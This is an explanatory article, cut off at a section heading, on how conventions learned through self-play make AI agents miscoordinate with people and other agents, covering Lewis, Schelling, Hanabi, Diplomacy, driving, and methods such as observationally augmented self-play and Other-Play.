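# How social conventions cause miscoordination between AI agents and human partners

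## Conventions, coordination games and agents trained with copies of themselves

Miscoordination between an AI agent and a person occurs when both want the same result and could achieve it together, but fail because each carries out part of a different plan. It can happen whenever more than one plan would work. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor can pass if both keep left or both keep right, but they collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right. People mostly avoid such failures by following conventions. Software agents that learn by practising with one another also acquire conventions, but these may differ from the ones people use. Research on the problem takes its concepts from the philosophy and economics of the 1960s and its experiments from machine learning.

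### Lewis's account of convention

Most later work on convention starts from the analysis that the American philosopher David Lewis gave in *Convention* (1969). *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still describes it as arguably the received view in philosophy. Lewis began with coordination problems, in which several agents each choose an action, the outcome depends on all their choices, and their interests largely coincide. Some combinations of choices are equilibria, meaning that no agent could have done better by acting differently while the others acted as they did. Lewis required a coordination problem to have at least two combinations that meet a stronger standard. In each of them, nobody would have been better off if any one agent, himself or someone else, had acted otherwise, and each agent strictly prefers his own part to the alternatives. Sensible people who understand the situation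 will usually find such a combination if there is only one, but when there are two or more, they can understand the situation perfectly and still fail to choose the same one.

One of Lewis's examples is a telephone call that breaks off when both parties want to keep talking. If both dial, each gets a busy signal, and if both wait, nothing happens. One has to dial while the other waits, and it matters little which. In Oberlin, Ohio, Lewis's home town, the telephone service used to cut off every local call after three minutes. Residents soon settled into a rule that the original caller rang back, which lasted a decade or so, until the cut-off ended. Lewis pointed out that other rules would have worked almost as well, such as having the call returned by the person who received it, the older of the two, or the one whose name came first in the alphabet. The example also shows that people can coordinate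 by doing different things.

Driving on the right in the United States has the same structure. Each driver keeps right because he expects oncoming drivers to keep right. He could also be fined for driving on the left, but Lewis thought the fine made no important difference, because the driver would drive on the left if everyone else did, even at the risk of a fine.

On this account, conventions persist because people who have seen a problem solved one way expect others to solve it that way again, which gives them a reason to do so themselves. Each new success adds another precedent. But precedents can be ambiguous. Suppose that Ann rang Ben yesterday, the line dropped, and Ann rang back. Today Ben rings Ann and the line drops. "Do what we did yesterday" could mean that Ann rings back or that the original caller, now Ben, does. Lewis's answer was that people mostly notice the same analogies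 and ignore the rest. A machine-learning system won't necessarily notice the same analogies as people do.

Lewis's full definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out clause by clause, comes to this. A regularity in how the members of a population behave in a recurring situation is a convention if:

1. everyone follows it;
2. everyone expects everyone else to follow it;
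3. everyone has roughly the same preferences among the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone prefers that all follow it, provided that all but at most one do;
5. some other regularity, which nobody could follow at the same time, would have earned the same conditional preference.

All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis later relaxed the clauses to allow for occasional exceptions. The fifth clause makes conventions arbitrary, in that the situation does not determine which of the candidates people adopt.

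Philosophers have attacked nearly every part of Lewis's account, and one objection bears directly on machines. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, as a matter of religion, that theirs is the only possible language. Their language is still conventional. Burge concluded that a convention is arbitrary because of the situation and the accidents of history, and that the participants need not think about it at all. His version suits trained software better than Lewis's does, because no one has to decide whether a neural network has common knowledge of anything. Here, a convention is a regularity that people or agents follow because they expect their partners to follow it, where another regularity would have served as well. For a trained agent, "expect" means that training has fitted its choices to partners who behave that way.

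Lewis required only that the alternatives to a convention be good enough for everyone to go along if the others did, so they need not be equally good. *ConventionPlay* (2026), a machine-learning paper, likewise allows some conventions to yield much higher returns than others. It treats a convention as a feature of two agents' joint behaviour, and knowing that feature is enough for them to coordinate.

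### Focal points

People who face a coordination problem for the first time have no precedent to follow. The economist Thomas Schelling studied this case before Lewis. In informal questionnaires reported in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he asked people to imagine that they had to meet someone in New York City, with no agreed place and no way to communicate, and that the other person faced the same problem. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. When asked to guess the hour as well, nearly all chose noon. When asked to name the same side of a coin as a partner, 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails.

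Schelling called such an answer a focal point, an option that stands out to people and so draws their choices without communication. People choose Grand Central because it is prominent and unique, not because the payoffs favour it over a thousand other places. In one of his map experiments, with a single house and many crossroads, the eleven people who headed for the house all met, while the four who headed for a crossroads picked four different ones.

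Schelling called his sample unscientific and noted that the New York result might reflect the fact that his respondents lived in New Haven, Connecticut. Decades later, in Steelman's interview *Thomas Schelling* (2005), he said that many of them had been students at a time when most New England colleges admitted only men or only women. Couples met in New York, where the trains ran to Grand Central and people waited at the information desk. Later students, he said, "almost never give that response". A focal point therefore depends on a population's shared background and can disappear within a generation.

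### The matching game and incompatible conventions

The smallest coordination game has two players and two options. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, two friends, A and B, want to have dinner together and do not care whether they eat at Luigi's or Fabio's. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes to Luigi's** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
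| **A goes to Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game has two pure equilibria, in which each player picks one option with certainty. In one, both go to Luigi's, and in the other, both go to Fabio's. A player who switches alone from either equilibrium gets 0 instead of 1. If both players choose by tossing a coin, they meet half the time.

A should go to Luigi's whenever she thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to go there. This threshold depends on the payoffs. Lewis gives a variant in which players get 3 for meeting at the first place and 1 for meeting at the second, while a player who goes alone gets −26 at the first place and 0 at the second. If p is the probability that the partner goes to the first place, the expected payoff is 3p − 26(1 − p) for going there and 1 − p for going to the second, so the first is the better choice only when p exceeds 0.9. A player who is 80 per cent sure that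 her partner will go to the first place should therefore still go to the second. When a mismatch would cause a large loss, a vague idea of the partner's convention may not be enough to act on.

If A follows the Luigi's convention and B follows the Fabio's convention, each plays its part of an equilibrium correctly, but together they get nothing. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2019) defines two conventions as incompatible if combining one player's part of the first with the other player's part of the second does not produce an equilibrium. The Luigi's and Fabio's conventions are incompatible because, in this mismatch, either player could gain by switching alone.

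Many famous successes of game-playing AI came in games where players cannot miscoordinate by following different conventions. Chess, Go and two-player poker are zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. Such games may have many equilibria, but if the two players choose their strategies from different equilibria, each still gets the same expected payoff. A program therefore needs to find only one equilibrium, whereas in a cooperative game its partner must also be playing the same one.

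### Telling a convention failure from other failures

People who are competent and share a goal can still fail to coordinate if they follow different conventions. A careful British driver who pulls out on the left on her first morning in France can drive, and she wants what everyone else on the road wants, but she is following another population's convention. Her error differs from that of a learner who knows that traffic keeps right but drifts over the centre line on a bend because he lacks skill. It also differs from a conflict of goals, as when two drivers want the last parking space and one must go without, even if each predicts exactly what the other will do.

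Changing partners helps to distinguish these cases. The British driver has no trouble back in Britain, whereas the learner drifts in either country. Telling the British driver in time which side the French use would also remove most of the danger, but two drivers who want the same parking space would still be in conflict even if they knew each other's plans.

Players' interests can also partly conflict. Suppose A prefers Luigi's and B prefers Fabio's, but both would rather eat together than apart. Lewis still counts this as a coordination problem as long as their conflict of interest is small compared with what they gain by meeting.

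### Self-play, cross-play and zero-shot coordination

In machine learning, an agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action from what it has observed. Reinforcement learning builds a policy by trial and error, adjusting it towards actions that led to reward. When a task needs two players, the easiest partner for the developer to supply is another copy of the agent. This is called self-play, a term that covers both training and testing an agent with copies of itself or with the partners that learned alongside it. If self-play converges, it converges to an equilibrium, but nothing in the process ensures that other players use the same one. *Convention for One Thought* argues that even a single person can have conventions in roughly Lewis's sense, arbitrary habits that coordinate her earlier and later selves. An agent that has practised only with its own copies is in a similar position.

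Cross-play tests how well agents coordinate with unfamiliar partners by pairing agents that were trained separately. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) uses the example of robots that learn by self-play to avoid one another. In each training run, the robots all learn to swerve left or all learn to swerve right, more or less at random, so robots from different runs crash half the time.

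Experimenters record the results in a cross-play matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the average score when agent i takes the first role and agent j the second. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) explains that the self-play score is the mean of the diagonal entries, the cross-play score is the mean of all the others, and the gap between the two scores measures incompatibility. If two of four training runs on the dinner game end at Luigi's and two at Fabio's, the four diagonal entries are all 1, because every agent plays perfectly with its own partner. Of the twelve other entries, four are for agents with the same habit and equal 1, and the remaining eight equal 0. The self-play score is therefore 1, and the cross-play score is one third.

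A wide gap is good evidence of clashing conventions, though it can partly reflect a lack of skill. An unfamiliar partner may lead an agent into situations it never saw in training, where it may simply play badly.

Zero-shot coordination is the task of working with a partner one has never met, with no prior agreement and no further training. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) introduced the problem in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. They asked what learning method designers should all use if they build agents independently and cannot confer about particular tasks, but want their agents to work together. The strict version of the problem gives the agents no records of anyone's behaviour and no meaningful labels on their options, which rules out Schelling's focal points. It also assumes that the partner comes from a designer who is solving the same problem. *Expected Return Symmetries*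 (2025) calls zero-shot coordination a key benchmark for cooperation between humans and AI, but human partners don't fit either assumption, because they bring labels and precedents learned over a lifetime and no designer has optimised them to work with strangers.

For this reason, cross-play between agents is only a proxy for a test with people. Hu and colleagues defend it as a proxy that is easy to run, because if agents from separate runs of one method cannot play with each other, they are unlikely to play well with a human. But good cross-play does not imply that agents will coordinate with people. If a method sent every agent to Luigi's, its agents would have perfect cross-play but would fail to meet their human partners in a town where people go to Fabio's.

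### Two test games

Much of the evidence comes from two games. One is Overcooked, a cooperative video game that researchers have simplified to a small grid kitchen shared by two cooks. The cooks fetch ingredients, usually onions, put them in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and carry it in a dish to a serving counter. Each delivery earns points for the pair. The cooks cannot stand on the same square, so in a tight kitchen they can block each other, and they have to settle who fetches, who serves and which way each walks around the counter.

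Hanabi is a card game for two to five players. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a kind of team solitaire. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for every card on the stacks, up to 25. The game is difficult because players hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees everyone's hand except her own.

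On her turn, a player can give a hint, discard a card or play a card. To give a hint, she names a colour or a rank and points out all the cards in one teammate's hand that match it. Each hint uses a token, and the team starts with eight. Discarding a card recovers a token. She can play a card even if she knows nothing about it, but if it does not fit, the team loses the card and one of its three lives. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell players both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards they need to play. Good teams therefore use conventions that let a hint mean more than it literally states.

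In 2020 Hu and colleagues made an early and much-cited measurement of the problem in the game Hanabi. They trained twelve agents with the leading reinforcement-learning method for the game at the time, using four network designs and three random starting points for each. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their training partners, but only 2.52 when paired with one another. The team let players keep their points when the lives ran out. Such a game scores zero under the published rules, which could only have lowered the second average.

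An agent's score falls further the more its new partner differs from it. For a separate test with people, the same researchers picked an existing self-play agent partly for its good cross-play. It scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* therefore proposes pairing agents that also differ in the details of their implementation, though a human partner differs from the agent in far more ways than these.

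## How self-play settles on one convention among several

Two agents that learn a coordination game together have no reason to prefer one convention to another, but by the end of training they usually follow just one. Chance events early in training determine which one, and learning then amplifies their effects. The dinner game is small enough to work through this process by hand.

### Gradient ascent in the matching game

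Call the two options left and right. Player A chooses left with probability p and player B chooses left with probability q. They score 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, so their expected score is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

The first term is the chance that both go left, and the second is the chance that both go right. Many reinforcement-learning methods improve a policy by gradient ascent. They estimate how small changes to the policy would affect the score, then move the policy a small step in the direction that raises it. For A, the slope of the score in p is q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1. For B, the slope in q is 2p − 1.

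When p and q are both one half, both slopes are zero and the probabilities stay the same, because A does equally well with either choice against a partner who picks at random. But suppose chance leaves both players at 0.51. Each slope is now 0.02, so both players become more likely to choose left, which makes the slopes steeper. With a step size of 0.1, every update multiplies the distance from one half by 1.2. Both players choose left with probability 0.56 after ten updates and 0.96 after 21, and they always choose left after 22. If they had started at 0.49, they would have ended up always choosing right. In a real training run, the initial imbalance comes from the networks' random starting weights and the actions the agents happen to try.

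Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, analysed gradient ascent in all repeated games with two players and two actions each. They proved that either the players' strategies converge to an equilibrium or their average payoffs converge to those of an equilibrium. When a game has several equilibria, the starting point decides which one the players reach.

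In two separate runs of the matching game, agents score 1 with their own training partners. An agent from one run matches an agent from the other only if both runs settled on the same option, so the expected score between runs is 0.5. With n equally good options and no bias towards any of them, the expected score is 1/n. Longer training cannot raise it, because each run already has the highest possible score and the reward is the same for left and right.

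### Why self-play is safe in two-player zero-sum games

Now suppose A scores when the choices match and B scores when they differ. A's slope is still 2q − 1, but B's becomes 1 − 2p. If A favors left, B shifts toward right, and A then follows B toward right. With small steps, their probabilities circle around one half instead of settling at 0 or 1.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players lose nothing by choosing strategies from different equilibria. Any equilibrium strategy for player A guarantees her at least a certain expected payoff, called the value of the game, whatever player B does. If B also plays an equilibrium strategy, A can get at most that value, so her expected payoff is exactly the value.

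*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) argues that self-play could in principle solve any finite two-player zero-sum game, given enough computing power and memory. It argues that in games involving cooperation, even unlimited computing power does not guarantee good play with people. Language is its clearest example, because agents that developed their own way of communicating through self-play would almost certainly not arrive at English.

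The same research group had already compared the two situations within one game. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe and need temporary allies to make progress. In the "no-press" version they cannot talk, and one player's unit can support another's attack only if the two orders match exactly. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without any human games, in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021). In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA averaged 87 per cent of the score over 26 games against top human players, or 78 per cent after a correction for luck.

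In the seven-player game, an equal share of the score is 14.3 per cent. One DORA playing with six copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent built on human games, took 11.0 per cent, while one SearchBot playing with six DORAs took 1.1 per cent. DORA was then trained again from a different random seed. When one agent from either run played with six copies from the other, it took only 3.2 or 7.5 per cent, depending on which run it came from. Both runs used the same method, so lack of skill is unlikely to explain these low scores. They suggest that each run had learned its own way of cooperating, although no people played in the seven-player games.

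### Basins of attraction

A convention's basin of attraction is the set of starting policies from which learning ends at that convention. In the matching game, the players end up on the left if p + q starts above 1 and on the right if it starts below 1. The two basins are the same size, so a random start is equally likely to fall in either.

Self-play can be much less likely to reach the better convention because fewer starting points lead to it. In Lewis's variant of the meeting problem, a player who goes to the first place alone loses 26, so a player gains by becoming more likely to go there only when the partner goes there with probability above 0.9. The dividing line therefore moves to p + q = 1.8. If every pair of starting probabilities is equally likely, only 2 per cent of starts lead to the first place, even though meeting there has three times the payoff. Each player learns to avoid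 the first place before its partner has learned to go there reliably.

The starting point of training also matters in large games. Bakhtin and colleagues trained another Diplomacy agent by a similar method, but began with networks that had learned from human games. It took 36.3 per cent of the score among six SearchBots and only 3.2 per cent among six DORAs. Human play also influenced the agent during training, because it kept drawing its candidate moves from the original human-trained network.

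### Observationally augmented self-play

If small differences early in training decide the outcome, a small amount of information about the right convention might be enough to steer training towards it. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested this idea with an agent that can practise in a simulator before it joins an existing group, and that has a few records of what the group's members did in particular situations. These records may be far too few to teach the agent how to act in every situation, but if the group is known to be playing some equilibrium, the agent only needs them to identify which one.

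The direct approach would be to list every equilibrium and pick the one that makes the records most probable. This quickly becomes impossible as games grow. Lerer and Peysakhovich instead changed what the agents maximise during self-play. In their method, observationally augmented self-play (OSP), each agent maximises

expected reward + λ × Σ log π(a | s),

where the sum runs over the recorded pairs of a situation s and an action a, and π(a | s) is the probability that the agent's own policy gives to that action in that situation. The second term is the log-likelihood of the records, and it rises as the agent becomes more likely to do what the group did. The weight λ sets how much this counts against reward.

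In the matching game, suppose each player has one record of a group member going left. A's slope becomes 2q − 1 + λ/p, which is positive at one half, so the players no longer need a random deviation to start favoring one side. If both start with the same probability of going left and λ = 0.1, they settle on left from any start above about 0.36, compared with 0.5 before. With λ above 0.125, they settle on left from every start.

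The added term can also distort the game. With λ = 0.1, players who start below 0.36 settle at about 0.14, which is not a resting point in the original game. In an example from Lerer and Peysakhovich, five agents each earn a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. Forcing one agent to always choose A creates a new equilibrium in which the other four choose B. Reducing λ to zero during training avoids the problem, though a fixed weight of 1 worked in Lerer and Peysakhovich's experiments.

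The paper also proves a theorem about a simpler learning process, in which two players take turns switching to a best response, the policy that scores highest against the partner's current policy. Their starting policies take the recorded action in every recorded situation and are random elsewhere. The theorem requires that the process always converge and that the game have a form of strategic complements, meaning that when one player's policy moves closer to a convention, the partner's best response moves closer too, or at least no further away. In driving, for example, the more consistently others keep right, the more reason each driver has to keep right.

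Under these conditions, records of the group's convention never shrink its basin of attraction, and a record of at least one particular situation strictly enlarges it. Changing the actions of a starting policy outside the basin to the convention's, one situation at a time, eventually produces the convention itself, so one of the changes must move the policy into the basin. A record of that situation can do the same. The theorem does not establish how much larger the basin becomes, and it does not cover neural networks, whose behaviour in one situation cannot be changed without affecting their behaviour in others. The case for OSP itself therefore rests on experiments.

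#### Traffic, language and hunting

In the first experiment, ten agents moved around a grid and could see only their immediate surroundings. Each earned 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 5 for hitting another agent. Across 20 training runs, two conventions emerged, driving on the left and driving on the right. Agents scored well with their training partners but worse among nine agents that followed the other convention. With OSP, 20 recorded actions, two from each agent, were enough to guide a newcomer to the group's side of the road. Cloning, which trains an agent only to copy recorded actions, did not produce a competent driver from the same records.

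The second experiment had a speaker who knew which of three landmarks was the goal and a listener who had to move there. The speaker could send any of 20 symbols. A working language needs a different symbol for each landmark, which allows 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 languages. Speakers and listeners from separate runs did poorly together. Cloning worked for a new speaker, who only has to learn three symbols, but a cloned listener failed badly, scoring below the plotted range with fewer than 1,024 records. OSP reached high scores with relatively few records. The listener also has to learn how to move, which it can practise in self-play without any records of the group.

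For the third experiment, Lerer and Peysakhovich used a version of the stag hunt. Two agents on an eight-by-eight grid earned 1 point for stepping on a plant and 5 points each for stepping on a stag at the same moment, but an agent that hunted the stag alone earned nothing from it. Ordinary self-play never produced joint hunting, so the researchers had to change the payoffs to train hunters for the newcomer to join. With a moderate number of records from these hunters, agents trained with OSP often learned to hunt under the original payoffs. They outscored pairs that had trained together by ordinary self-play, because those pairs had learned to collect plants instead.

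All the groups in these experiments consisted of trained agents, so the results show that OSP can recover a machine's convention but don't establish whether it can recover a human one. The method also needs a group with a stable convention and records of its members acting on it. If half the drivers in the records kept left and half kept right, the log-likelihood term would favor neither side. Because learning stops before the agent meets its partners, OSP cannot correct a wrong choice afterwards.

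### Learning from actions without their circumstances

Recording what people do is often easier than recording what prompted it. A French driver who has just arrived in England can see that cars keep left without knowing what each driver saw before turning the wheel. In *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions*, Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020) added records of actions alone, which they call unpaired data, to OSP. What they call paired data also includes the situation in which each action was taken.

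One method trains a second network to distinguish the agent's actions from the group's. The agent is rewarded for fooling this network, doing the task, and matching examples that pair situations with the group's actions. It therefore learns to use each action about as often as the group does, which rules out many policies. With six equally likely situations and two actions, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible policies. If the group takes each action in three situations, only 20 policies have the right frequencies. If it takes one action in five situations and the other in one, only 6 do. A few paired examples can then show which of the remaining policies the group follows.

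Tucker and colleagues tried the method on three tasks. In one, a speaker guided a partner to a target. In another, three agents had to sort themselves by number, and in a third, one network had to reconstruct images of handwritten digits from another network's compressed code. In each task, with at least one amount of paired data, the adversarial method did as well as the alternatives did with twice that amount. The method still needed some paired data to be of benefit. In the speaker task, with 4,096 unpaired messages, it clearly beat OSP when given two, three or four paired examples, but with none or one it failed to match messages to their meanings.

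Too little unpaired data can make the agent worse at its task. If the records contain only one action, the second network pushes the agent to use that action everywhere, even when the task requires others. Tucker and colleagues saw this problem in early versions and note that it is easy to detect, because the agent fools the second network while its self-play score falls. They dealt with it by collecting more unpaired data and giving the adversarial term less weight.

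### Anchoring self-play to a model of people

Researchers have since mostly used human records to train a model that imitates people. They then run self-play with a penalty that grows as the agent's action probabilities move away from the model's. Because the model can estimate what a person would do in situations outside the records, it can guide the agent in every situation that comes up in training, whereas the extra term in OSP applies only to recorded situations.

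In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues found that a Diplomacy agent that started self-play from an imitation model still drifted away from conventions that suit people. They kept the penalty for departing from the imitation model throughout training and tested the result in 200 games, each with one program and six anonymous human players. Two versions of their agent, Diplodocus, had the highest average scores among all participants who played more than two games. Unlike the experiments with OSP, these games tested the agent with people, though Diplomacy players also compete with one another.

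#### Thirty minutes of driving

It was still unclear how much human data an anchor needs. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) measured this for driving. The agents earned 1 point for reaching a destination and lost 1 for colliding or leaving the road, and they practised in simulation for the equivalent of about 63 years. The anchors learned from between 10 minutes and 30 hours of recorded human driving. In the main test, the agent drove one car through 10,000 unfamiliar scenes while the other road users repeated their recorded movements. The last row of the table shows SMART, a leading imitation model.

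| Human driving used | Method | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Self-play | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | Anchored self-play | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | Anchored self-play | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | Anchored self-play | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | Anchored self-play | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| 52 days | Imitation with fine-tuning | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

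Anchoring self-play to thirty minutes of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. But the anchored agents left the road more often, so the share of scenes completed without either failure barely changed, from 96.7 to 96.8 per cent. Some of the improvement probably has little to do with choosing among equally good conventions, because plain self-play produced much faster drivers, which finished a scene in 38 time steps on average, against 64 for the anchored agents. The anchored agents also kept larger gaps and gave way at junctions, which is closer to what people mean by a driving convention.

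The test is limited because recorded road users cannot react. Agents that Cornelisse and colleagues trained directly against the recordings had an even lower rate of at-fault collisions with recorded road users, 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, but did worse than the anchored agents when driving among their own copies. The anchored agents' at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 per cent in the 200 hardest scenes. None of the agents has driven among people on a real road.

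*SPACeR* (2025) had earlier used a large model of human driving as the anchor. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that SPACeR's training also included recorded pedestrians and cyclists, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from the anchor.

#### A weaker result in Hanabi

Small amounts of human data have helped less in Hanabi. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, released records of 1,858 two-player games and tested agents with human proxies, which are models trained on human play to stand in for human partners. Plain self-play averaged 10.16 points out of 25 with the proxies, and anchored self-play averaged 12.76. Off-belief learning, which uses no human data and is discussed below with signals, averaged 21.04. The proxies were also trained with anchored self-play, on a much larger set of human games, which if anything should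 have favoured the anchored agent.

The number of recorded actions alone does not explain the difference from driving. The 1,858 Hanabi games contain about 120,000 moves, while 30 minutes of driving, recorded ten times a second, gives about 18,000 moments. But the Hanabi players used many techniques in different combinations, and an imitation model trained on these 1,858 games averaged only 2.12 points with the proxies. The proxies themselves were trained with the same general method on 101,096 games and averaged 22.76.

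## Ties between equally good options

Records of human behaviour can show an agent which convention to adopt. Without them, the agent needs a tie-breaking rule to choose among options that earn equal rewards in the task. A program that works alone can use any such rule. For example, a route planner that finds two equally fast routes loses nothing by always taking the first one in its list.

The tie-breaking rule starts to matter when the agent's choice has to match someone else's. In the dinner game, an agent that always goes to Luigi's will always meet a partner who breaks the tie the same way, but will never meet one who always goes to Fabio's. With the second partner, the agent would do better by tossing a coin.

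### The lever game

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever without talking, and they score only if they pull the same one. If every lever pays 1, they can do no better than choose at random, for an expected score of 0.1. Now suppose one lever pays 0.9 and the other nine still pay 1.

Agents that learn by self-play settle on one of the nine 1-point levers, because a pair that has trained together can match on it every time and score 1 instead of 0.9. But all nine give the same reward, so separate training runs settle on different levers. Two strangers who each pull a 1-point lever match one time in nine, for an expected score of 0.11. They would score 0.9 if both pulled the odd lever, but Hu and colleagues point out that this is the one lever self-play would never choose.

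Strangers also gain nothing by hedging. If each pulls the odd lever with probability x and otherwise pulls one of the nine at random, their expected score is

0.9x² + (1 − x)²/9.

This comes to 0.11 when x is 0, about 0.25 when x is one half, and 0.9 when x is 1.

The case for the odd lever similarly depends on how the partner reasons, as Johannes Treutlein and colleagues point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*. An agent trained to do well with a population of self-play agents would spread its choices over the nine 1-point levers. None of those partners ever pulls the odd lever, so choosing it would earn nothing.

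### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues turned the reasoning behind the odd lever into a training method called Other-Play. It starts from a list of the task's symmetries, which are relabellings of its states, observations and actions that leave its dynamics and rewards unchanged. Their example is a robot in a room with a goal at the centre. If the designer mirrors the room from left to right and swaps the commands for left and right, the robot faces the same task. Mirroring the room from top to bottom, or both ways at once, also works if the matching commands are swapped. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine 1-point levers is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the 0.9-point lever is not, because it changes the rewards.

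More exactly, a relabelling φ is a symmetry if it satisfies three conditions for all states s and s′, actions a and observations o:

- P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a), so the task moves between states with the same probabilities;
- R(φ(s), φ(a), φ(s′)) = R(s, a, s′), so it pays the same rewards;
- O(φ(o) | φ(s), φ(a)) = O(o | s, a), so the agents receive corresponding observations.

A symmetry φ can also relabel a policy π. If π takes an action in some situation, the relabelled policy φ(π) takes the relabelled action in the relabelled situation. For example, if π always pulls lever 3 and φ swaps levers 3 and 7, then φ(π) always pulls lever 7.

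Self-play looks for the pair of policies π₁ and π₂ with the highest expected score J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play instead maximises the average score over all the symmetries, with the partner relabelled at random:

E over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂)).

In the lever game, a pair that always pulls lever 3 now scores only one ninth, because relabelling sends the partner to each of the nine levers equally often. A pair that always pulls the odd lever still scores 0.9, because relabelling never moves that lever. Hu and colleagues trained agents on the game from 30 random seeds. The agents that used Other-Play settled on the odd lever and also scored 0.9 with partners they had not trained with.

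In practice, the designer changes what the agents see and leaves the learning algorithm alone. At the start of each training game, the program draws a separate random relabelling for each agent and applies it to everything the agent sees and does until the game ends. For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues used the 120 permutations of the five colours. Suppose one agent gives a hint that it sees as red. The program translates this into the real colour, perhaps green, and then into the partner's label for green, perhaps blue. The hint still picks out the right cards, but a code such as "red means play your first card" no longer works, because the partner sees a red hint as red only a fifth of the time.

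Because Other-Play only changes the agents' view of the task, it can run on top of most self-play algorithms. *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (2026) applies it to agents that must choose between two guesses, so that they prefer one only when their own observations give them a reason. The paper also extends Other-Play to games in which the agents' rewards differ and each agent maximises its own expected reward.

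#### The claim that Other-Play is optimal

Hu and colleagues claimed that Other-Play is the best method that independent designers could agree on. They reasoned that relabelling both agents in the same way changes nothing, so relabelling one agent at random, as Other-Play does, gives the same expected score as relabelling each agent separately. If two designers share no labels, each in effect ends up with a random relabelling of the policy, even when both find the same one. The policy with the highest Other-Play score therefore gives them the highest expected score.

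By this argument, a designer whose counterpart uses Other-Play cannot do better with a different method, and no other pair of methods that is stable in this way earns more. The argument depends, however, on there being only one policy with the highest Other-Play score, not counting relabelled versions of it.

### Other-Play in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues published the first large test in 2020. They started with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), the method described earlier that averaged 23.97 with training partners and 2.52 with strangers. They then trained twelve agents with Other-Play, twelve with an auxiliary task and twelve with both. In the auxiliary task, the network also had to predict whether a card was playable, safe to discard or unknown.

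| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play raised the cross-play average by almost 13 points while barely lowering the self-play score. The auxiliary task raised the cross-play average by 15 points without shuffling the colours. Hu and colleagues attribute this gain to the task encouraging agents to act on what they can actually know about their cards. Combining the two changes gave the best result.

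Among SAD agents trained with Other-Play, those with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly with one another. Agents with more complicated networks developed strategies that differed from one another, so they scored lower with agents they had not trained with.

Hu and colleagues also found that one SAD agent named the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card in its hand, while another took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card. Other-Play removed codes like these. An agent trained with it mostly used colour hints to ask its partner to keep a card, or to narrow down what a later rank hint meant. Experienced players do not usually play this way, but Hu and colleagues found it easy to understand.

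Some arbitrary codes survived Other-Play. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card in the partner's hand. Shuffling the colours cannot disrupt this code, because the code treats all five colours alike. The hint could equally have meant "play the fourth card", and a partner using that code would have played the wrong card. Off-belief learning, discussed below with signals, deals with such codes more directly.

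#### Twenty human players

Hu and colleagues then tried Other-Play with people. They recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with an agent trained with both Other-Play and the auxiliary task and one with an existing self-play agent, in random order. The players knew nothing about how either agent worked. Two different people played each shuffled deck, one with each agent, so neither agent had easier deals.

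People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost 45 per cent of games with the Other-Play agent by running out of lives, compared with 85 per cent with the self-play agent. As in the tests between agents, players kept their points in those games. The Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and scored lower on three. Hu and colleagues cite a hand-written agent from 2017, designed to play well with people, which had averaged about 15 points with them.

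The trial was small, and it does not isolate the effect of relabelling, because the researchers downloaded the self-play agent from earlier work instead of training a version of the other agent without Other-Play. The self-play agent's result is still a reason to be cautious about cross-play scores, because it had averaged 20.99 with agents from other random seeds but scored less than half that with people.

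### Two best policies that clash

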